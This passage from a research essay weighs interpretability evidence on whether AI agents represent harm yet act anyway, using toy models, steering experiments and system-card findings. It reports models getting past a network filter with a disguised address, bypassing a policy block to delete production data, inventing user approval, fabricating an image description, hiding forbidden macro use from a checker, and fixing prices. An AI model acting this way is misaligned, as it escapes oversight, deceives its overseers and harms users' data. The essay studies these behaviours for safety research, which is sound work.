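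In runs without steering, the researchers also found that positive-emotion vectors were more active, and negative-emotion and rigor vectors less active, on the turns before a destructive action than before a harmless thinking block in similar transcripts. We would not expect this pattern if the model were usually alarmed and acted anyway. But the two groups differ in whether the model acts or thinks, as well as in whether the result is destructive, so the vectors may predict only whether the model will pause. A comparison with harmless actions that were also taken without deliberation would be more informative.

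### A risk feature with opposite effects

In the toy model, strengthening the harm representation never makes the harmful action more likely, and weakening it never makes the action less likely. The "unsafe and risky code" feature from the credential search doesn't behave like this.

Amplifying the feature strongly reduced the search for credentials. The model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, but the model didn't refuse. It worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the intrusive approach. In some other settings, moderate amplification of such a feature made the bad action more common, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic reports that bad actions decreased well before steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent, so general damage to the model is an unlikely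 explanation for the decrease.

Anthropic explains this by saying that these features represent both the content of a transgressive action and a negative attitude towards it. At low strength, the feature mainly brings the action to mind, which makes the model more likely to take it, while at high strength the negative attitude triggers a refusal. In support, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and high in arousal, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged".

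That evidence is fairly weak. The feature's cosine similarity with each of the top three vectors was 0.13, so less than 2% of its squared length lies along any one of them. The ten vectors probably also resemble one another, so they are probably not independent confirmations. The steering results are better evidence for a dual role.

We can give the toy model a dual role by replacing its formula with

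m = 2s − 1 − 4·max(0, s − c)

Here s is the strength of the feature and c is the point at which the negative attitude begins to count. The term 2s reflects the fact that a model can't take an approach that it hasn't thought of. As before, the model acts with probability sigmoid(m). These invented numbers reproduce both patterns:

| Strength of the feature (s) | Chance of the bad act if c = 1 | Chance of the bad act if c = 1.5 |
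|---|---|---|
| 0 (suppressed) | 27% | 27% |
| 1 (normal) | 73% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 5% | 27% |

With c = 1, as in the credential search, raising or lowering s makes the bad act less likely. With c = 1.5, a moderate increase in s makes the bad act more likely, but with larger increases, refusals make it less likely again. When c = 1, the rate of bad acts is 27% at both s = 0 and s = 2, but for different reasons. At s = 0 the model rarely thinks of the bad act, while at s = 2 it thinks of it and usually refuses. Researchers who counted only the bad acts could not tell these cases apart.

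The credential search result undermines the ablation test for outweighed knowledge. In the original toy model, removing an outweighed harm representation makes the act more likely, but in the credential search, suppressing the risk feature made the act less likely. The experiment therefore doesn't directly support the speculation that the user's goal outweighed the risk. It doesn't refute the speculation either, because suppressing the feature seems to have removed the idea of the act along with any objection to it.

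A better test would remove the objection but keep the idea. Researchers could let the model write out its plan, so that the idea stays in the input, and then suppress the feature while the model decides whether to go ahead. If suppression now made the search more likely, the feature had probably been inhibiting the search.

The amplification result is somewhat easier to interpret. It shows that this feature can stop the action when amplified. But the feature may have had no restraining effect at its normal strength, and strong amplification may activate a pathway that was inactive during the original session.

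Another possible explanation is that the model is repeating a habit learned in training, without weighing anything. Anthropic cut transcripts off before a misaligned action and had both the base model and the post-trained model continue them. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and was overeager more often, but its deception and destructive actions were modestly less common. In some cases, a simple search for key phrases found training data that had reinforced closely related behaviour. A model could repeat a rewarded habit even while a risk feature is active. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a steering result from one version of a model may not hold for the next.

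### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, relies more on verbalizers. Probes ran on every transcript during most of post-training. A Claude-based investigator then examined the most suspicious transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, looking for conflicts between the model's internal states and its stated reasoning.

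In one test, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter rejected its first attempt to fetch data. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, but its next command disguised the address to get past the filter. At the tokens of the disguised address, the verbalizer described a deliberate trick to bypass the filter. This is good evidence that the model's stated reason was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about what the model represented when it chose the evasion, because part of the disguised address was already in the input at those tokens.

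A fabricated image description is a cleaner case, although it involves dishonesty rather than destruction. A user asked about an image, but the input contained only a placeholder. The model described the image in detail without expressing doubt, while the verbalizer's outputs repeatedly described the content as fabricated. The model used no extended thinking in this conversation, so those outputs can't have come from an admission in its written reasoning.

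Anthropic also repeated the resampling of truncated Claude Code transcripts, this time measuring only the models' behaviour, not their awareness of wrongdoing. The AI judge saw the tool calls but not the model's reasoning or commentary. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have a wider impact.

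Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the same kind of investigation on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. One recurring theme was that the model was aware, as it acted, that an action was destructive or out of scope. Another was that it internally represented consent that the user had never given.

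In the example of false consent, the model tried to delete rows from a production table, but a policy block stopped it. In its visible reasoning, it considered either using a workaround or handing the operation back to the user, and it chose the workaround without asking. Just before it acted, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model believed the user had already approved. If that is right, the model acted on a false belief that made the deletion seem acceptable, rather than overriding its knowledge that it lacked permission.

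The timing is better here than in the internet case because the reading came before the action. The verbalizer might still have invented the approval, especially as the model had just been reasoning about whether to involve the user, but behavioural evidence makes this explanation less worrying. Anthropic had already reported that early users of Mythos 5 saw rare cases in which the model hallucinated a user's approval for a risky action. Anthropic's monitoring also found one case in which the model fabricated a user message confirming a change to an experiment and then made the change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what the user had authorised when it worked around a safety check. These cases don't show what the models believed, but mistaken or invented permission is evidently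 a pattern in their behaviour.

Researchers could test whether the false consent mattered by removing the model's representation of it just before the action. If the model then asked the user, the false consent was probably part of the reason it went ahead. If it used the workaround anyway, the false consent may have been a rationalisation that made no difference.

### What "awareness" means in these reports

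Anthropic's claims about awareness are stronger in the summaries than in the analyses behind them. The key findings for Mythos Preview say that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". The detailed section describes features that indicate "some degree of awareness" that an action is unsafe or against the rules. In the case of the credential search, there was no clear evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong.

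In the executive summary for Mythos 5, Anthropic again writes without qualification of the model's reckless and destructive actions that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". In the key findings, Anthropic limits this claim to some cases. In the methods section, it warns that verbalizer outputs are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. On their own, these outputs indicate that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that it is reasoning about them or acting on them.

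That warning matches the difference between encoded and retrieved information. A model can associate a command with "policy violation" because commands of that type often violate policies. To be aware of wrongdoing as most readers would understand it, the model has to represent that this command violates a policy that applies here. "Awareness" in these documents covers at least four things: recognising a sensitive kind of operation, recognising that an action gets around a check, believing that doing so is wrong, and planning to hide it. The leaked-answer episode is good evidence of planning to hide it, but the credential search is good evidence only that the model recognised a sensitive kind of operation.

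A useful control would keep the commands the same and change the authorisation. Suppose a "policy violation" feature is active in 60 of 100 sessions in which the model takes credentials without permission. If the feature is active in only 5 of 100 sessions in which the owner has explicitly approved the same commands, that is a strong sign that the model represents the lack of permission. If it is active in 55 of the approved sessions, we learn almost nothing about whether the model represents permission.

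Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and attempts by Mythos 5 to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. These figures don't measure how often signs of awareness accompany such behaviour, or how often the same signs appear when nothing is wrong. Words such as "often" and "regularly" are hard to interpret without those rates.

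The missing rates matter more with the verbalizers. Suppose a verbalizer wrongly mentions rule-breaking at 1% of tokens. In a passage of 50 tokens, the chance of at least one false mention is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The chance of two or more is only about 9%, so it makes sense to look for recurring concepts, as Anthropic does. But these figures assume the errors are independent, and neighbouring tokens share context that could mislead the verbalizer at all of them.

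Some outputs are also hard to take literally. When Mythos 5 ended a long programming session, the verbalizer gave "visual fatigue" as part of the reason, which a language model working on code presumably doesn't have. The activations may have contained something about declining returns or a growing risk of mistakes, and the verbalizer may have described it in the words a tired person would use. "Knowingly breaking the rule" could likewise be a translation of something less definite.

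Anthropic checked the verbalizer against contrast vectors for one related concept, whether the model represents that a grader will score its work. The two methods broadly agreed, although sparse autoencoders failed to detect the concept. The same check would be valuable for wrongdoing, particularly with contrast prompts that differ only in whether the user has given permission.

Outside testers have found some relevant evidence in models' text rather than their internal states. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5 run a vending-machine business against other agents. In results that Anthropic published, Andon Labs reported that the model described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". This is clearer evidence than most of the internal readings that a model represented its action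 as wrong before taking it. The model also reasoned that its customers weren't real, which may have made the harm seem acceptable. But this belief didn't remove all its ethical restraints, since it refused to commit insurance fraud in the same simulation, even under pressure.

Checking the internal findings is much harder for outsiders, because Anthropic has not released the models' weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had non-public access while testing Mythos 5, but the access it describes provided the probabilities of certain output tokens, not activations. No outside replication of the white-box results appears to have been published. Commentators have to rely on Anthropic's descriptions, and in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the reviewer admits to skipping parts of the 319-page document. Researchers could, however,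 repeat the main experiments on models with public weights. Cutting transcripts before a destructive act, steering with emotion vectors, and varying the strength of a risk feature require nothing specific to Claude. A replication could also include harmless tasks and versions in which the act is authorised, which would make the results easier to interpret.

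## Whether "outweighed" can be shown

Suppose a harm probe responds strongly at the decision position and the agent deletes the colleagues' folder anyway. It is natural to say that the agent knew about the harm but cared more about something else. Getting from the probe's score to that conclusion takes six premises:

1. The agent's activations encode harm.
2. What they encode is the model's own representation of the harm this act will do.
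3. That representation is active when the model selects the act.
4. It pushes against the act.
5. Something else pushes harder towards the act.
6. The model does not regard the act as permitted or unreal.

Probes often recover harm-related information from acting agents, so there is usually little doubt that the activations encode it. Whether the information concerns the particular act is less certain, because a probe can respond to the topic, the wording or the coming command. Some readings taken before an action suggest that the model already represented something wrong with it, but many published readings were taken too late to settle this. There is little evidence that such a representation makes the act less likely, and in the credential search described earlier, suppressing a risk feature made the act less likely.

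The conclusion holds only if all six premises are true, so someone who is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, should be only 53% confident that the harm was outweighed.

### What the competing push could be

Because agents choose with some randomness, an agent can delete the folder even when the harm pushes against the deletion more strongly than the task pulls toward it. In the toy model, m = T − w·h is the pull of the task minus the push from the harm, and an agent with m = −1 still deletes the folder in 27% of runs. To rule out such a case, researchers can rerun the agent many times from the same point and check that it deletes the folder in more than half of the runs.

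Even then, T could stand for many things, such as the goal of freeing disk space, a habit from training, or a tendency to finish a half-completed plan. The agent's own explanation may not help. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hospital's agent sends patient records to an outside service for faster processing "due to time pressure". This explanation identifies a pressure to send the records, but the agent may never have considered the patients' privacy.

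Finding a goal feature active beside a risk feature doesn't show that the goal outweighed the risk either. Anthropic found this combination in the credential search and speculated that the goal had outweighed the risk. But suppose an agent acts whenever its goal feature is above some threshold, regardless of its risk feature. On an urgent and dangerous task, both features will be active every time it acts, even though the risk feature doesn't affect the choice. To show that an agent weighed the two, researchers need evidence that both features affect the same choice, and that strengthening one can offset strengthening the other.

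### Varying the reward and the harm separately

A factorial experiment could provide this evidence. Researchers would write four versions of the disk case. The disk is either fairly full or about to crash an important service, and the colleagues' files are either old logs or the only copies of their current work. Here is what the toy model predicts for an agent that weighs the two:

| Version | T | w·h | m | Deletion rate |
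|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward, low harm | 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Low reward, high harm | 2 | 3 | −1 | 27% |
| High reward, low harm | 4 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| High reward, high harm | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% |

Raising the severity of the harm and the reward by the same amount brings the deletion rate back to where it started. The more severe harm lowers m by 2 at either level of reward, but it lowers the deletion rate by 46 percentage points when the reward is low and only 22 when it is high. Researchers should therefore compare log-odds, the scale on which m is measured, rather than percentages. They should also check that the model perceives the severity as intended. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes an earlier study of trade-offs in which some models treated "extremely mild" pain as severe.

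However, deletion rates alone can't show that an agent weighs the harm against the task. An agent might stop whenever it notices the harm and otherwise delete the folder. It might also notice harm more often when it is severe and less often when the task is urgent. If it noticed the harm in 27%, 73%, 5% and 27% of runs, it would produce exactly the rates in the table without any weighing. A good harm probe would distinguish this agent from one that weighs the harm against the task. In runs that end in deletion, the harm representation would still be active in the weighing agent but inactive in the other.

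The task could also weaken the representation of harm instead of overcoming it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes that a task's framing selects which features lead when the model considers a moral problem, and suggests testing whether a competing frame displaces the ethical features. In the disk case, researchers could keep the harm the same and increase the urgency. If the harm representation stays equally strong and deletions increase, weighing is a reasonable explanation. If the representation fades as the urgency grows, it was at least partly displaced.

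The last step is to steer the harm and goal representations separately. If the agent weighs harm against its goal, adding to the harm representation should make deletion less likely, and adding the right amount to the goal representation should cancel that effect. This should hold in all four versions, and the steering should not change how willing the agent is to run harmless commands.

### Trade-offs in models' choices

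*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) comes closest to this design but studies only the model's outputs. It combines 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could either do the harm to protect the goal or refuse and lose the goal.

They first measured the two sides separately. The model compared pairs of goals, saying which would be worse to lose, and pairs of harms, saying which was more severe. From these comparisons, they gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. They then predicted the model's choices in the conflicts with

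D ≈ α + β_G·G − β_H·H

where D is the log-odds of choosing the harmful option and α, β_G and β_H are fitted constants. This has the same form as the toy model. It explained 56% of the variation in conflicts left out of the fitting, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the severity of the harm raised this only to 59%.

This is good evidence that both considerations influence the model's answers. But the prompt describes both and asks the model to choose, which encourages the model to compare them. An agent facing a full disk would have to recall the harm without being told about it.

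In their less explicit tests, the model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in a sentence and in 73.8% when it had to make a tool call, although the goals and harms were the same. The response format may therefore be part of what pushes an agent towards an act, regardless of how important its goal is.

The researchers also put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated mailbox. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when it was told in the prompt that this was the only way to protect the goal. The rate was 25.4% when the model had to work that out itself, and 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant messages. In that last version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so the low rate doesn't show that the harm usually outweighed the goal. Of the remaining runs, about 18% ended in the harmful action.

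*ManagerBench* (2025) also varies harm and benefit separately. Every model tested chose the harmful option less often when it affected a larger share of people. A larger operational benefit led some models to choose it more often, but had little effect on the most cautious ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For these models, harm may rule out an option whatever the benefit. Alternatively, the benefit may have an effect that is hard to see when harmful choices are already rare. For example, raising m from −5 to −4 raises the rate of harmful choices only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

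A harm can also affect how well a model does a task, not just whether the model does it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers told models that doing a writing or translation task well would lead to something harmful. Even with refusals removed, this work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work on the same tasks without a harmful consequence. An agent might similarly carry out a harmful task but do it badly.

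### Trade-offs in activations

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines both sides of a trade-off inside four models. The models read descriptions of 768 patients and classified each one's diabetes risk as high or low. The prompts also stated how much worse it would be to miss a future case than to raise a false alarm, or the reverse.

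Decision theory gives the correct way to combine these. A model should answer "high" when the probability of diabetes exceeds

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is about 95%. Answers should therefore shift towards "high" as misses become worse relative to false alarms, and towards "low" as false alarms become worse relative to misses.

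Probes recovered the patients' risk with an AUROC of about 0.83, roughly as well as conventional classifiers using the same data. They also recovered which error the prompt described as more costly. But the answers moved in the correct directions in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording when the stated cost of one error rose from 2 to 20 times that of the other. Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased the sentence about costs. In most of the failures, raising the stated cost moved the answers in much the same direction regardless of which error it applied to.

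A model can encode both a risk and how serious a mistake would be without combining them properly. The evidence about seriousness is weaker than the evidence about risk, because the prompts differed in wording and a probe could detect that difference. The study also didn't intervene on the activations.

When no costs were stated, all four models leaned towards "high". Llama-3.1-8B, for example, flagged 88% of the patients who developed diabetes and 51% of those who didn't. Liu and colleagues call this an implicit default trade-off. We could also calculate one for an agent that deletes folders, since any pattern of choices implies some weighting of benefit against harm. But the calculation wouldn't show that the agent had represented the harm, let alone compared it with the benefit.

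Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, look for the outcome of a conflict between values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They give each value a score computed from the activations and subtract one from the other:

m_ij = P_i − P_j

A larger margin m_ij predicts a response that favours value i over value j. Across five models, the margins predicted which value the response would favour for pairs whose labels were not used in fitting, with an average AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81. Steering Qwen2.5-7B in opposite directions shifted its responses by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for random directions.

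This makes it likely that the directions are related to how the model resolves such conflicts. But the researchers chose the subtraction, and the model may not compute the two scores and compare them. In the main version of the method, all the scores are multiples of a single number read from the activations, so changing one changes the others. The margin is therefore more like m in the toy model than like separate readings of T and w·h. The outweighed and unretrieved agents in our first table both had m = 1, so we couldn't tell them apart even with a perfect reading of the margin. Che and Wu say that identifying the mechanism the model uses would require further causal tests.

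*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, finds that a direction for dilemmas draws about equally on the directions for the two conflicting moral claims, and interprets this as "understanding before choice". But about 88% of the dilemma direction lies outside the space spanned by those two directions. We would also expect a model that has just read about both claims to represent both, whether or not it then weighs them.

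In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-it a simple decision involving pain or pleasure. Probes could detect both the type and the intensity, and steering along a direction for pain and pleasure changed the model's preference between two answers. The direction can therefore affect the choice, but this intervention changes only one side of it. To show that the model weighs the two sides, one would also have to change the representation of whatever competes with the pain or pleasure and test whether the two effects can cancel. *BACH-V* (2026) may help with that, since its probes for particular values, trained on abstract text, also respond to those values when a model makes decisions.

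### Cutting deliberation short

An increase in harmful acts doesn't necessarily mean that the model weighs the task against the harm differently. Anthropic's "relaxed" vector may have made destructive actions more common by making the model deliberate less, so that it worked out the harm less often. In that case, the task and the harm would each have the same weight as before.

A person in a hurry might decide that checking a folder isn't worth the time. That person is weighing the delay against the chance of finding a problem, not against the loss of six colleagues' work. If the work were then lost, we would normally call the person careless rather than say they had decided the loss was acceptable.

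The same problem can affect the factorial experiment, because urgency may increase deletions by making the agent think less. To test this, researchers could insert the same written reasoning, including a statement of the harm, in every version and measure what the agent does next. If urgency still increases deletions, reduced deliberation can't be the whole explanation. The test would show whether urgency can override a harm already stated in the agent's reasoning, but it wouldn't show that the agent weighs harms it has to work out for itself.

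### Acts judged permitted

The sixth premise fails if the agent thinks that someone entitled to approve the act has done so. One of Shang and colleagues' case studies is about sharing customers' personal data with an outside party. Models that at first withheld the data shared them once the user had authorised this in advance and become unavailable. The data were the same in both versions, so the potential harm to the customers was no smaller.

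This could mean that the models judged that the sharing was permitted. But the models also couldn't ask the absent user for confirmation, so they might have chosen the only remaining way to complete the task. A cleaner test would vary the authorisation and the user's availability separately.

Crossing permission with the severity of the harm would also show how permission works. In the table, T = 2, and w·h is 1 for the smaller harm and 3 for the larger one.

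| How permission works | Deletions with low harm | Deletions with high harm |
|---|---|---|
| No permission | 73% | 27% |
| Permission switches off the effect of the harm | 88% | 88% |
| Permission adds 2 to the pull of the task | 95% | 73% |

If permission stops the harm from affecting the model's decision, the harm's severity makes no difference and "outweighed" is the wrong word. If permission instead adds to the model's tendency to do the task, the harm still counts against acting, and more so when it is severe. "Outweighed" would then be partly right, although permission would be part of what outweighed the harm.

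*Instrumental Choices* (2026) has a useful control for the benefit side of the trade-off. In two versions of its tasks, the agent has permission to take a shortcut, but the shortcut helps in only one. If agents take it more often when it helps, permission alone can't explain the difference. To make the same comparison for harmful acts, researchers would need to establish what the agent believes about its permission, especially since some Claude models appear to have imagined approval.

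### Acts believed to be part of a test

An agent may also go ahead because it thinks the folder and its owners aren't real. Anthropic measured how often Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test during automated audits, in which another AI system stages risky situations. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of Claude's turns. Most of these signs appeared only in a verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

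In 465 transcripts of real coding sessions with about 2,700 turns, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model thought it was being tested in only seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. The model never mentioned being tested. This belief is therefore unlikely to explain most harmful acts in ordinary coding sessions, although it could be more common in sessions where something goes badly wrong. The measurements are also uncertain, because a contrast vector for evaluation awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

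Anthropic then suppressed three related directions in an earlier version of the model: those for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

Suppressing the model's belief that nothing was real made it behave worse, which suggests that suspecting a test usually restrained it. If that belief had been causing the harmful behavior, suppressing it should have made the model behave better. In one audit, for instance, the model refused to help a user buy highly enriched uranium on a fictional darknet market, while the verbalizer described a safety evaluation. The blackmail experiment discussed earlier also supports this, since ablating words like "fake" made blackmail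 more common.

But an average can hide differences between agents, since some may become more careful when they suspect a test and others less careful. Chen, Su and colleagues found that how often agents misbehaved depended strongly on how real the scenario was made to seem. As we saw earlier, Claude Fable 5 reasoned while fixing prices that the customers in its simulated business weren't real.

Awareness of a test can also give an agent a stronger motive to complete the task. In one training episode, the instructions forbade Mythos Preview to use macros. It used them anyway and claimed in an unused variable that it hadn't. The verbalizer's output described an attempt to fool an automated checker. An agent in this state may just want a good grade, without thinking that the harm is unreal. Anthropic didn't test whether the awareness caused the behaviour.

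Researchers could take a particular deletion, suppress the agent's representation of being tested just before it acts, and rerun the agent from that point many times. Fewer deletions would suggest that believing it was being tested had made the act seem acceptable or more rewarding, while more deletions would suggest that the belief had been holding the agent back. Researchers would need separate directions for the belief that the owners are fictional and the belief that someone is grading the agent to tell whether it holds the first or only the second.

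### Whether a disconnected agent is indifferent

An agent that represents a harm and acts anyway could be called "indifferent" in two senses. In the broad sense, its representation of the harm is active but doesn't affect what it does. In the narrower sense, it must understand the harm and give it little weight.

The disconnected agent is a good test of both. Its harm representation has no effect on the choice (w = 0), so the broad definition counts it as indifferent. This has some appeal, because what matters to the colleagues is that the loss could become far worse without making the deletion any less likely.

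But a driver who sees a pedestrian and presses a brake that doesn't work also fails to stop, and it would be strange to call that driver indifferent. On the narrower definition, the disconnected agent may be like this driver. Its representation of the harm never reaches the computation that weighs different considerations, so the agent never assigns the harm a weight, even a low one.

The toy model can't distinguish these cases, because w = 0 describes both a missing connection and a complete lack of concern. Researchers might be able to distinguish them by having the agent write that the deletion will destroy its colleagues' work. This could work because, in the experiment on judgment and action, the written word "BLOCK" affected a model's next action much more than the internal state behind it did. If the agent stops after writing the sentence, the original problem was probably a missing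 connection, although the sentence may also have worked as an instruction. If it carries on, a low weight becomes more plausible.

Llama-3.1-8B still acted unsafely in about half of the cases where Shang and colleagues' judges found that its reasoning had identified the risk and predicted its consequences. It may have given the harm little weight, but it may instead have strongly favored completing the task or treated the act as permitted. To test whether an agent gives the harm any weight, researchers could offer it two equally easy and equally permitted ways to free the same amount of space, only one of which destroys the colleagues' files. An agent that gives any weight to losing the files should prefer the option that keeps them. If the agent has just described the loss and still chooses between the two at random, both definitions would probably count it as indifferent.

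The narrower definition also overlaps with "outweighed". An agent with T = 1.2, w = 0.2 and h = 1 has m = 1, so it usually deletes the folder. The task outweighs the harm, but the harm has so little weight that many people would call the agent indifferent. In *Cash or Comfort* (2025), models decided for a user whether to accept money in return for some inconvenience. Most had a fairly sharp point at which the payment became too small for the inconvenience, so both seem to have influenced their choices. Yet Llama and Gemini gave the user's time so little weight that they would accept waits of up to five hours for about €1.
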